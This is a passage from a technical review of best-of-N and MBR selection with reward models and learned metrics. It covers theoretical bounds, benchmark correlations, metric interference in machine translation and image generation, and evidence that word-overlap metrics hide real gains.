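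As with Huang and colleagues' bound, an intermediate $N$ is best. A matching theorem shows that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than the minimum of $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\mathcal{E}_M$ over $M$. Best-of-N with the right $N$ achieves this minimum up to a logarithmic factor. It also uses samples efficiently, because in some cases every method needs roughly $M$ samples even with a perfect reward model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) had already found in worked examples that best-of-N's trade-off between win rate and KL divergence was close to the best possible.

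### Why the new grader changes the verdict

According to Sriraman and Block, the earlier negative results rely on a few answers that the base model rarely produces but that have a high true reward. Suppose ordinary answers have rewards between 0 and 0.1, and one answer in 1,000 has a reward of 1. A selector that misses the exceptional answer and returns an ordinary one from the top 1% loses at least 0.9 in reward. But that ordinary answer beats about 99% of the base model's answers, so finding the exceptional one would raise the win rate by at most about one percentage point.

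The new measure of error, pairwise error, also matters because it counts every misordered pair equally, so a cautious method gains no extra information from the size of a score. A small squared error, by contrast, means that large mistakes must be rare, and the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues uses this by weighting candidates according to the size of their scores. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures are equal up to a constant factor, and tuned best-of-N is close to optimal under both.

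Large pools can be unsafe even when graded by win rate. In the earlier example, where one answer in 400 is worthless but scores highest, the reward model misorders only 0.5% of pairs. Best-of-20 has a win rate of about 91%, but best-of-400 wins only about 37% of the time, which is worse than a single sample.

Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw $N$ candidates and return one at random from the top $N/M$ by reward. With $N=400$ and $M=20$, an average of one of the top 20 candidates is worthless, so the risk of returning a worthless one is 5% and the win rate is about 93%. Drawing more candidates with $M$ fixed doesn't increase this risk, and the upper bound on the shortfall, roughly $\mathcal{E}_M+M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+1/N$, never increases with $N$. The developer still has to choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect most people to keep using plain best-of-N.

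They also prove that when the grader is win rate, the pessimistic method can have a shortfall any number of times larger than this variant's, even at its best setting. They add that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with a tuned $N$ mostly did better than the pessimistic method or needed fewer samples. But they ran no experiments, so they haven't shown that their variant works with real reward models.

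The guarantee also requires a far more accurate reward model than most developers have. If scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the reward model misorders a third of all pairs, so the bound on the shortfall in win rate is at least $N/3$. The shortfall can't exceed 1, which makes the bound uninformative from $N=3$ onwards. With 16 candidates, keeping $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ below 1 would take a correlation of about 0.98. Tuned best-of-N is optimal in that no other selector can guarantee much more, but with a typical reward model it may guarantee very little. Experiments are needed to determine whether it works well in practice.

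Win rate, as defined here, also assumes a single true order of answers. People might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function can reproduce those preferences. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) instead uses a pairwise preference model to find a mixture of the N candidates that does best against its strongest opponent. On a summarization task, its win rate matched that of a fine-tuned model.

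### A benchmark that predicts best-of-16

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a benchmark score predicts how useful a reward model will be as a selector. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of the six, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and passes if the good one gets the highest score. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

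Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven evaluations covering mathematics, code, reasoning, factual questions, instruction following and general chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected one answer per prompt. Across the reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average best-of-16 score. The correlation was weaker on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and on PopQA, a test of factual recall. Results on those two evaluations also correlated less with results on the other five.

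The 0.87 correlation is across reward models, not within a pool. A developer can use it to choose a reward model but not to predict how much that choice will improve on a single sample, because the correlation would be the same if every best-of-16 score were ten points lower.

The correlation also depends on including some very bad reward models. Malik and colleagues list benchmark and selection scores for 17 reward models, and the correlation among these is 0.92. It drops to 0.66 without the three weakest, which come from a group the researchers deliberately spoiled by reversing the preference labels. One reward model with a benchmark score of 66.7 averaged 50.0 as a selector, while a spoiled model with a benchmark score of 42.0 averaged 49.8.

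The result also depends on the generator. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models of about the same size, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. They chose the weaker Tulu model because its answers varied more. The result therefore applies best to generators that still make many mistakes on the task.

The same benchmark poorly predicted results in reinforcement learning, where the reward model's scores are used to train the generator. The best selector of the 17 averaged 56.4 in best-of-16. A generator trained with it scored 54.5 on a separate set of tasks, while generators trained with several weaker selectors scored about 60. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to building the reward model from a different base model than the generator. Best-of-N seems less sensitive to this mismatch, since it picks from the answers of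 an unchanged generator.

Other tests found a much weaker link between how well reward models score on benchmarks and how well they select answers. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) tested best-of-16 selection on 500 hard questions about images. Of the versions compared, the one that selected answers best was the worst at judging them in a recent reward benchmark. For personal preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.26 between three benchmarks and best-of-N results.

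### Four types of reward model in 14 subjects

Much of the evidence for reward models comes from mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared four types of reward model on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option questions in 14 categories, from law to engineering. An outcome model scores the solution as a whole, while a process model scores each step. Either can produce its score directly or write out a check of the solution first. The outcome model that writes checks ends each one with "Yes" or "No", and its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over ten checks.

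All four types learned from solutions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to other MMLU-Pro questions, with labels for correctness. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five generators, with 16 candidates in every column except the first:

| Generator | Single answer | Majority vote | Outcome model, direct score | Outcome model, written check | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
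| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 65.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 90.2 |

The written-check model recovered 42% to 59% of the headroom, and the direct-score model recovered 26% to 48%. These shares probably understate the models' performance, because sixteen blind guesses at a ten-option question would include the right option 81% of the time. Lee and colleagues found no subject in which the written-check model did notably worse than the others. It also did best on a set of graduate-level science questions, and best or about equal to the best on medical and legal ones.

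Process models had done well in mathematics but lost their advantage here. They use the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution, so one misjudged step can give a correct solution a low score. If a model judges each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge every step correctly in about 90% of correct 5-step solutions, but in only about 55% of correct 30-step solutions. Process models also tend to reject solutions in which a mistake is later corrected. The step labels came from a language model rather than a person, and the resulting noise added to these problems.

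Written checks took 0.057 seconds per solution, about 114 times as long as the 0.0005 seconds for a direct score. In the same scoring time, a developer could score far more candidates directly, although generating those candidates would also take compute.

The results were least encouraging for the 70-billion-parameter generator. With direct scores, accuracy fell from 72.5% with 8 candidates to 72.2% with 16, about the same as majority voting. The drop could be noise, but accuracy had clearly stopped improving. With written checks, it still rose, from 75.4% to 76.0%. The reward models were trained on a much weaker generator's solutions, which may be why the direct-scoring one did poorly. These results show what reward models can do after training on labelled answers to similar questions, not what off-the-shelf preference models can do.

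### Larger pools and worse failures

Neither set of experiments went beyond 16 candidates. With 16 candidates, half of the picks come from the top 4.2% of the reward model's score distribution, and with 1,000, half come from the top 0.07%. In the example where one answer in 400 is worthless, a pool of 16 includes such an answer only 4% of the time. The flaw would therefore have little effect on a reward model's results at $N=16$, and a benchmark with four answers per prompt would rarely reveal it.

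More training data raises the peak gain in gold reward, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gain fit a straight line when plotted against the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

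Win rate also ignores how badly the losing answers fail. In the one-in-400 example, best-of-20 wins about 91% of comparisons but returns a worthless answer 4.9% of the time, nearly 20 times as often as a single sample. That may be acceptable if the worthless answer is a dull poem, but not if it is a dangerous drug dose. Sriraman and Block prove more generally that if rewards have no upper limit, then for any selection method there are cases with a tiny pairwise error and an arbitrarily large loss of expected reward. In Wachi and colleagues' experiment with the Beaver reward model, the share of unsafe answers rose by 4.3 percentage points. That would lower the win rate by at most 4.3 points, and slightly better answers to other prompts could offset that drop.

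These objections matter little when a developer draws 4 to 16 candidates from a small or mid-sized model and a bad answer does little more harm than a mediocre one. Examples include exam-style questions and drafts of text or code that a person will review. The reward model should suit the task, so a general one shouldn't be used to judge personal style. The developer also needs some independent grades to choose the number of candidates, since the reward model's own score is always best for the largest number. About 400 human comparisons at each setting would measure the win rate to within roughly 5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large gain or loss but not the small differences between neighbouring settings.

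## The view that scores rise because the grader resembles the selector

Few developers can pay for hundreds of human comparisons at every setting, so most studies of best-of-N grade with another automatic metric. That metric often resembles the selector, for example because it belongs to the same family or was trained on the same human ratings. On this view, part of the reported gain from extra samples is metric interference. The selector picks outputs that it overrates because of its own faults, and a grader with similar faults overrates them too.

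The extreme case is grading with the selector itself. This amounts to oracle selection, so the score rises with N whatever the selector measures.

### Large gains on the metric, none from human raters

Kovacs and colleagues selected among their 128 Gemini translations per sentence with one metric after another, then graded every set of picks with all the metrics. MetricX made its selections through MBR decoding, and three of the resulting scores show the pattern:

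| Grader | Greedy decoding | Selected with MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX error (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.656 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| Sentence BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 |

Selection reduced the error by 58% according to MetricX but made the translations 31% worse according to sentence BLEU. Human raters agreed with neither metric, and they did not rate translations selected with a single metric above the greedy ones. The neural metrics overestimated the selected translations relative to the human ratings, even when a different neural metric was used for selection. Selection with an ensemble of metrics did beat greedy decoding.

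Single-metric selection may still have improved on a random draw from the pool. Greedy translations are often better than random samples, so that improvement may only have made up for the quality lost by sampling. But the comparison with greedy decoding is the one that matters to a developer, since greedy decoding generates one translation instead of 128.

Something similar happened at WMT in 2024. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) describe how Tower-v2, a translation model from their own company, Unbabel, competed using COMET-based MBR decoding. It came first in all 11 language pairs according to the automatic metrics, but not according to the human raters.

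### How a shared bias inflates the gain

Pombal and colleagues define interference formally. Normally a metric $\mathcal{M}$ scores a model's translation $h(x)$ of a source $x$ against a reference $r$, as $\mathcal{M}(x,h(x),r)$. Under interference, some metric $\mathcal{M}'$ has already influenced the translation:

$$\hat q=\mathcal{M}\big(x,\,h(x;\mathcal{M}'),\,r\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}'$ is either $\mathcal{M}$ itself or a metric that correlates with it for reasons other than quality. Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished outputs, as in best-of-N, and indirect when it is used to shape the model's weights, for example by filtering the training data.

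The correlation formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a selector's score for a candidate is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts: true quality, a bias that other metrics share, and noise of its own. Let their variances within a pool be $V_q$, $V_b$ and $V_e$, so that the selector's standard deviation is $\sigma_S=\sqrt{V_q+V_b+V_e}$. The average gain from $N$ candidates then depends on the grader:

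- Graded by the selector itself, the gain is $(V_q+V_b+V_e)\,M_N/\sigma_S$.
- Graded by a metric with the same bias but separate noise, it is $(V_q+V_b)\,M_N/\sigma_S$.
- Graded by a metric with neither the bias nor the noise in common, it is $V_q\,M_N/\sigma_S$, which is also the gain in true quality.

With variances of 1, 1 and 2 and a pool of 16, the gain is 3.5 on the selector's own score, 1.8 on a related metric and 0.9 in real quality. Switching from the selector to the related metric removes the inflation due to noise, but the measured gain is still twice the real one. All three gains grow with $N$ in the same proportion, so the shape of the curve can't show how much of the gain is real. Scores on the related metric would rise steadily even if $V_q$ were zero.

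The same model suggests why ensembles help. Averaging four metrics of this kind would cut the noise variance to a quarter and raise the true gain from 0.9 to 1.1. But averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the metrics share, so even an unlimited number of them would raise the gain only to 1.25. An ensemble also uses up metrics that might have served as independent graders, which makes human ratings more important.

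A selector and a grader may share a bias toward literal wording. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) examined translations of social-media posts, which often lose their point when translated literally. In 29.36% of the validation samples, xCOMET gave a score above 0.7 to a translation that human annotators rated 1 or lower. The average human rating for error-free translations was 2.3. Cultural errors made up 26% of the dataset but 46.9% of these overrated translations. Several metrics scored severely flawed translations higher than error-free ones. A large pool is likely to contain a literal version of a joke or an idiom. If the selector and grader both overrate literal translations, the selector would pick that version and the grader would count the choice as an improvement.

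Metrics from different teams can share a bias because the field judges them by the same tests. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that WMT's standard method of ranking metrics gives more weight to adequacy (whether a translation keeps the meaning) than to fluency (whether it reads well). Metrics that also favor adequacy rank higher, so developers who aim for a high rank tend to build metrics that favor it.

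### Changing the grader

If shared bias matters, the measured gain should shrink as the grader becomes less like the selector. It does so in an experiment by Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. M2M100, a small translation model from 2020, produced 256 English–German candidates per sentence, and MBR with COMET selected among them. They also computed the oracle score for each grader. The last column of the table gives the gain from COMET selection as a share of the gain from oracle selection, both measured from a baseline without MBR:

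| Grader | Baseline | Selected with COMET | Oracle | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 75.1 | 83.1 | 85.8 | 75% |
| CometKiwi | 74.1 | 78.9 | 82.8 | 56% |
| BLEURT | 53.8 | 57.1 | 67.7 | 24% |
| BERTScore | 78.0 | 79.0 | 85.1 | 13% |
| chrF | 50.4 | 51.0 | 65.9 | 4% |
| BLEU | 23.2 | 22.7 | 41.9 | −3% |

CometKiwi belongs to the same family as COMET. BLEURT is a separate network, also trained on human ratings. BERTScore compares texts using a general language model's internal representations, without training on ratings.

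COMET reached the 75% in the top row without access to the reference during selection, while MBR with BLEU achieved only 5% of the possible gain in BLEU. This suggests that COMET's score depends heavily on the source and the candidate, and much less on the choice of reference. Using other candidates as stand-in references therefore does little to make the selector differ from the grader.

Apart from shared bias, the ordering could arise because COMET, CometKiwi and BLEURT all detect real improvements that word counts miss. Chance matches also inflate the oracle gains for BLEU and chrF, which lowers their shares and exaggerates the contrast.

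Neural metrics can also disagree with each other. Pombal and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2 write 20 candidates for each English–Chinese segment from WMT 2023:

| Selector (MBR) | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX error | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
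| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Selecting with either COMET or BLEURT lowered the other's score. After selecting with COMET, a paper would report an improvement if it graded with CometKiwi and MetricX, but a decline if it graded with BLEURT and chrF. COMET's score rose by 1.16 points, which would ordinarily mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues consider that figure too high here because of interference. Of the four translation directions they tested, English–Chinese showed the strongest effects. In the other three, neural selection improved scores on the neural metrics but still lowered chrF and BLEU.

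Language-model judges showed the same pattern. On Chinese–English, MBR with Prometheus 2, an open-weight judge, raised that judge's average rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting with COMET instead raised the Prometheus rating only to 3.58.

To separate real gains from inflated ones, Pombal and colleagues compared COMET selection on the smaller Tower-v2 model with greedy decoding from the 70-billion-parameter version, which translates better without using a metric to choose outputs. With the larger model, COMET and chrF changed in the same direction on more than 70% of segments. With COMET selection on the smaller model, they did so on about 63%, and on roughly a third of segments COMET rose while chrF fell. A line fitted to the results showed COMET rising by almost 2 points where chrF didn't change. Selection with BLEURT also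 raised COMET above the level that chrF would predict, though by less. BLEURT is a poor check on COMET because the two metrics have a correlation of 0.75 across segments.

These comparisons would look the same if chrF had failed to detect a real improvement, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the analysis with human scores from WMT 2024. They compared both GPT-4, which human raters had ranked best in English–Chinese, and the larger Tower-v2 with COMET selection to the same four rivals. For a given lead in human score, Tower-v2 had a larger lead in COMET than GPT-4 did. This is the best evidence that the inflation is real, although some of the gap could reflect differences between the two systems other than their decoding.

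### Correcting the scores

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, called MintAdjust. It estimates the score that a metric would have given a translation if the metric had played no part in choosing it. For COMET, it works as follows:

1. Take greedy translations from a model and score them with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
2. Train a random forest, which averages many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
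3. For translations that COMET selected, compute the other four scores and replace the actual COMET score with the prediction.

Suppose ordinary translations with a certain set of scores on the four metrics average 85 on COMET. If a COMET-selected translation has the same four scores but gets 88 on COMET, the method lowers its COMET score to 85. The method needs no human ratings, but it discards any real improvement that only COMET detects. The four input scores are also somewhat inflated, since three of them come from neural metrics with similar training. Pombal and colleagues expect the separate biases to dilute one another.

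They tested the correction on the WMT 2024 systems, looking at every pair that included Tower-v2 with COMET selection. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, is the average of

$$1-|p^h-p^m|$$

where $p^h$ and $p^m$ are the p-values from the human ratings and from the metric for the claim that one system beats the other. A metric gets a high score if it ranks systems as people do and with similar confidence.

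The correction made almost no difference overall, as COMET and MintAdjust both had an accuracy of 0.828. Against the strongest competing systems (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), it raised accuracy from 0.678 to 0.685. Another version, which used only reference-based metrics as inputs and learned from many systems' translations, reached 0.866 over all pairs. But it was the best of 18 versions on the same test data, so some of its lead is probably luck. A simple average of the same metrics scored 0.846, which suggests the choice of inputs mattered more than the correction.

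Without correction, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX each scored between 0.820 and 0.822, slightly below COMET, even though COMET had selected the translations under evaluation. chrF, an overlap metric and the least related to COMET, scored only 0.596. Switching to another neural metric therefore didn't make the rankings more accurate, and switching to an overlap metric made them much less accurate.

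Soetedjo and colleagues try to correct the selector instead. MBR with 256 candidates and 256 stand-in references produces a table of 65,536 scores. Their method, SVD-MBR, uses singular value decomposition to rewrite the table as a sum of simple patterns and keeps only the one, two or three largest. They reason that real agreement among the candidates forms large patterns, while a metric's errors are scattered.

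With BLEURT as selector, keeping only the largest pattern raised BLEU from 21.8 to 22.3, still below the 23.2 achieved without MBR, and lowered BLEURT by 1.0. With COMET as selector, it changed each of the six scores by less than 0.1. One likely reason is that the method keeps systematic bias. If COMET overrates literal translations whichever reference it uses, that bias forms a large pattern of its own.

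### Beauty and accuracy in generated images

Image generation allows a test of this view with selectors that have little in common. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-N on 200 prompts with FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model. It generated 96 images per prompt, each from different random noise, and one of several selectors chose the image to return. The Aesthetic Score predicts how people would rate an image's looks and ignores the prompt. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt. ImageReward predicts human preferences more generally. An ensemble ranked the images by each of the three scores and returned the one with the best average rank.

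| Selector | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting images for looks raised the Aesthetic Score by 10% and lowered CLIPScore by about 3%. Selecting for a match with the prompt raised CLIPScore by 15% and lowered the Aesthetic Score by 2%. Ma, Tong and colleagues call this "verifier hacking". The term is a little strong, since the two metrics measure different things and an image can be more attractive but less faithful to the prompt. The losses could still matter for some uses. On a second benchmark, which tests whether images show what the prompt describes, selecting for looks lowered the score for textures from 0.63 to 0.58.

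The last column of the table comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which rated each image on five qualities, including accuracy and originality. Ma, Tong and colleagues added it because the ensemble had used all three of the other scores. The rating rose with every selector, so selection seems to have produced better images overall. But with aesthetic selection it rose only 2%, compared with 10% for the Aesthetic Score itself. The researchers didn't check Gemini's ratings against human ones, so Gemini may share some of ImageReward's biases.

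Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, found the same trade-off in Infinity-2B, a model that builds an image from discrete tokens. With 390 images per prompt, selecting for looks raised the Aesthetic Score from 6.06 to 7.19 and lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.67. CLIPScore had already fallen to 0.68 with 54 images.

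Riise and colleagues also plot each selector's highest score in pools of up to 500 images. All three curves rise with the logarithm of the pool size, and they conclude that larger budgets consistently improve quality. The curves can't support that conclusion, because each one measures a selector's picks with the same score used to choose them. The drop in CLIPScore shows that at least one aspect of quality got worse while the Aesthetic Score rose.

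### When unrelated graders agree

Metric interference can't explain all the gains from best-of-N. Lee and colleagues graded exam answers with an answer key, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues graded code with hidden tests. Neither method scores wording, so a reward model can't share a bias toward certain wording with it. Metric interference is mainly a problem in translation, images, chat and other open-ended tasks, where the usual grader is another learned metric.

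Even on those tasks, agreement among unrelated graders is evidence of real improvement. In the model with three variances, a grader that shares neither bias nor noise with the selector measures the true gain on average. In Soetedjo and colleagues' results, for example, MBR with chrF raised COMET and CometKiwi by 0.6 points each and BLEURT by 1.0, and it didn't lower any of the six scores. Those gains are much smaller than the 8.0 points that COMET selection added to COMET, but they are harder to attribute to a shared bias. With the stronger Tower-v2 model, Pombal and colleagues found no such benefit on English–Chinese, where chrF selection left COMET slightly below greedy decoding, at 87.15 against 87.22.

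Pombal and colleagues also found agreement among unrelated graders when they used metrics to filter training data. They trained small Gemma models on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. Selecting the examples with CometKiwi instead of at random improved all nine scores on English–Chinese, including BLEU, which rose from 21.7 to 26.2. Filtering clearly helped, but it's less clear which filter was best, because the model trained on examples selected with xCOMET scored highest on xCOMET, and the one trained on examples selected with MetricX scored highest on MetricX.

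Human ratings have sometimes confirmed the gains from selecting with a single learned metric. In 2022, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* reported that MBR with BLEURT significantly improved human evaluations of translations. Tan and colleagues, who selected with one fixed metric and graded with several others, also found clear gains in human ratings. Kovacs and colleagues' negative result may therefore depend partly on the generator. If a strong model's greedy translations are already good, a selector has less room to improve on them, and its errors account for more of the differences in its scores between candidates.

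Disagreement is harder to interpret than agreement, because a grader's bias can also be the opposite of the selector's. If the selector overrates free paraphrases and the grader underrates them by the same amount, then with the variances used earlier, the grader would report a gain proportional to $V_q-V_b$, which is zero, although true quality had risen by 0.9. The falls in chrF and BLEU under neural selection could therefore come from worse translations, good translations that use different words from the reference, or both. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that overlap metrics may be biased against neural selection, but leave open how much of the disagreement reflects worse translations.

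## The view that word overlap with a reference hides real gains

On this view, BLEU and chrF scores often drop when a neural model selects the translation, because good translations use different words from the reference. If a score stays flat as the pool of candidates grows, that may only mean that the metric doesn't measure the improvement. The best evidence comes from studies in which people graded the selected outputs.

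### Summaries chosen by ROUGE and by reward models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, compared the two kinds of selector. A 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post, and either ROUGE or one of three reward models selected one. Human labelers judged the selected summaries. ROUGE had the advantage of comparing each candidate with the summary that the post's author had written.

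Labelers' preference for ROUGE's picks peaked at a smaller pool size, and at a much lower level, than their preference for any reward model's picks. Past the peak, ROUGE's picks also got worse much faster. Even an early reward model, trained on about three-quarters of the data, did better than ROUGE.

The experiment used ROUGE to select summaries, but the result also applies when ROUGE is used to grade them. Correlation is symmetric, so if selecting by ROUGE barely improves human ratings, selecting by human ratings would barely improve ROUGE.

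Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often various judges agreed with a labeler about which of two summaries was better; random guessing would agree 50% of the time. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model at the same temperature, so these figures approximate agreement within a single pool of samples.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Another labeler | 6.7B reward model | ROUGE | Always choosing the longer |
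|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, trained on human summaries | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| 6.7B, trained on human summaries | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B, trained on human preferences | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |

For jointly normal scores, the share of pairs on which two judges agree gives their correlation:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

ROUGE's correlation with a labeler was therefore about 0.24 for the weakest model and zero for the strongest. On the strongest model's summaries, the smaller reward model agreed with labelers 57.4% of the time and with ROUGE 52.0% of the time, which gives correlations of 0.23 and 0.06. By the correlation formula, using this reward model to select from 64 summaries would raise the labelers' scores by 0.54 of a standard deviation and ROUGE by 0.15, so a plot of ROUGE against N would look almost flat even though the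 summaries had improved.

Part of the problem was the quality of the references, which were the authors' own summaries. Labelers gave full marks to only 23% of them, compared with 45% of the summaries from the 6.7B model trained on preferences. Scoring summaries by their similarity to a mediocre reference will penalize some that improve on it.

### A human translator with a low BLEU score

Some translation test sets have two independent human translations, so researchers can check BLEU directly by using one as the reference to score the other. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* did this for English–German and also had professional translators count errors, with 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones. The machine translations came from a model trained for the study. The baseline was beam search, which looks for the model's most probable translation. MBR decoding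 used 1,000 samples per sentence.

| English–German translation | BLEU | Human error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 0.39 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 2.14 |
| MBR with BLEURT (earlier version) | 29.2 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT (later version) | 25.4 | 1.66 |

The human translator's output scored almost 3 BLEU points below beam search, although beam search had five times the error score. If a perfect selector had picked the human's translations from a pool, a study that graded with BLEU would have reported a loss. Selection with the later version of BLEURT reduced errors by 18%, but it also lowered BLEU by 9 points, which many researchers would take as proof of failure.

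The pattern was weaker from German into English. BLEURT selection again lowered BLEU, from 33.1 to 28.4, and reduced the error score from 0.35 to 0.27, but the second human translation had more errors than beam search. Beam search made so few errors in that direction that there was little room for improvement.

### Translations selected from 1,024 candidates

The main evidence for modern language models comes from Tan and colleagues. They used five sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, without extra training. They took six high-resource language pairs (English into Chinese, Japanese, German, Spanish and Russian, and Japanese into Chinese) and one low-resource pair, English–Icelandic, from the WMT 2024 test set. The models sampled at a temperature of 1.0 from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability.

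A 2022 version of CometKiwi selected the translation and, to limit metric interference, was never used to grade it. The grades came from BLEU, chrF++ (a variant of chrF), and four neural metrics, all of which used the reference.

In the high-resource pairs, the neural scores kept improving up to 1,024 candidates. BLEU and chrF++ rose until about 16 to 32 candidates and then slipped. The English–Chinese results show how small the changes in word overlap were:

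| Model and pool size | BLEU | chrF++ | MetricX error | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, N = 1 | 35.2 | 29.7 | 3.10 | 73.6 |
| 7B, N = 8 | 35.8 | 30.5 | 2.52 | 77.0 |
| 7B, N = 1,024 | 35.4 | 30.5 | 2.31 | 79.1 |
| 14B, N = 8 | 38.0 | 32.2 | 2.31 | 79.1 |
| 72B, N = 1 | 40.6 | 34.0 | 2.53 | 77.3 |
| 72B, N = 1,024 | 40.6 | 34.5 | 2.14 | 80.9 |

On BLEU, 1,024 candidates gained the 7B model 0.2 points and the 72B model nothing. Human annotators, who rated English–Japanese translations from 0 to 100, saw much larger gains:

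| Model | N = 1 | N = 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.53 |
| 7B | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.76 |
| 14B | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.62 |
| 32B | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.88 |
| 72B | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.16 |

The human reference scored 73.49, slightly below the 72B model with selection. With 1,024 candidates, each model also beat a single sample from the next larger one, which never happened on BLEU or chrF++. Tan and colleagues suspect that word overlap misses such gains, especially when a translation captures more of the meaning but shares fewer words with the reference.

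The size of the gains is uncertain because the annotators rated only 50 segments per model size. If the gain varied between segments with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average would be about 7 points. The gains for the three smaller models would then be clear, but those for the 32B and 72B models could each be noise, although all five models improved. The 7B model's single samples scored below the 3B model's, which also suggests that the ratings are fairly noisy.

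The ratings also can't show whether translation quality fell when BLEU slipped at larger N. People rated translations only at N = 1 and N = 1,024, and BLEU in the Chinese results was no lower at 1,024 than at 1. Human scores might also have peaked at 32 candidates and then slipped. The ratings do support the narrower conclusion that BLEU badly understated the total gain.

The human ratings don't fully support the neural metrics either. On Chinese, the 7B model with 1,024 candidates did better than a single sample from the 72B model on MetricX and xCOMET, but was 5 points behind on BLEU. In the human ratings for Japanese, it was 2 points behind on a 100-point scale. Part of its lead on the neural metrics may be due to metric interference, since xCOMET belongs to the same family as the selector.

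### A small model with many samples or a large model with one

The choice of grader also affects whether best-of-N is worth its cost. Tan and colleagues estimate the arithmetic operations needed to generate $N$ translations as

$$C\approx 2\,\theta\,(P+NT)$$

where $\theta$ is the number of parameters in the model, $P$ is the length of the prompt in tokens and $T$ is the average length of a translation. Scoring adds a similar term for CometKiwi, which is small, with about half a billion parameters.

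If the prompt and the translation are each 100 tokens long, one translation from the 72B model takes about 29 trillion operations, and eight from the 14B model take about 25 trillion. Generating 1,024 candidates with the 3B model takes about 615 trillion, or 21 times as many as the single 72B translation, not counting the scoring.

For a given amount of compute, the larger models generally had better neural scores, but the 14B model did about as well as the 32B model. With around eight candidates, the 14B model matched or slightly exceeded a single sample from the 72B model on several neural metrics while using slightly less compute. It needs far less memory, about 28 GB at two bytes per parameter, compared with about 144 GB for the 72B model. (The paper gives 114 GB, which seems to be a mistake.) A developer with one mid-sized graphics card might therefore choose the smaller model and accept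 slower output.

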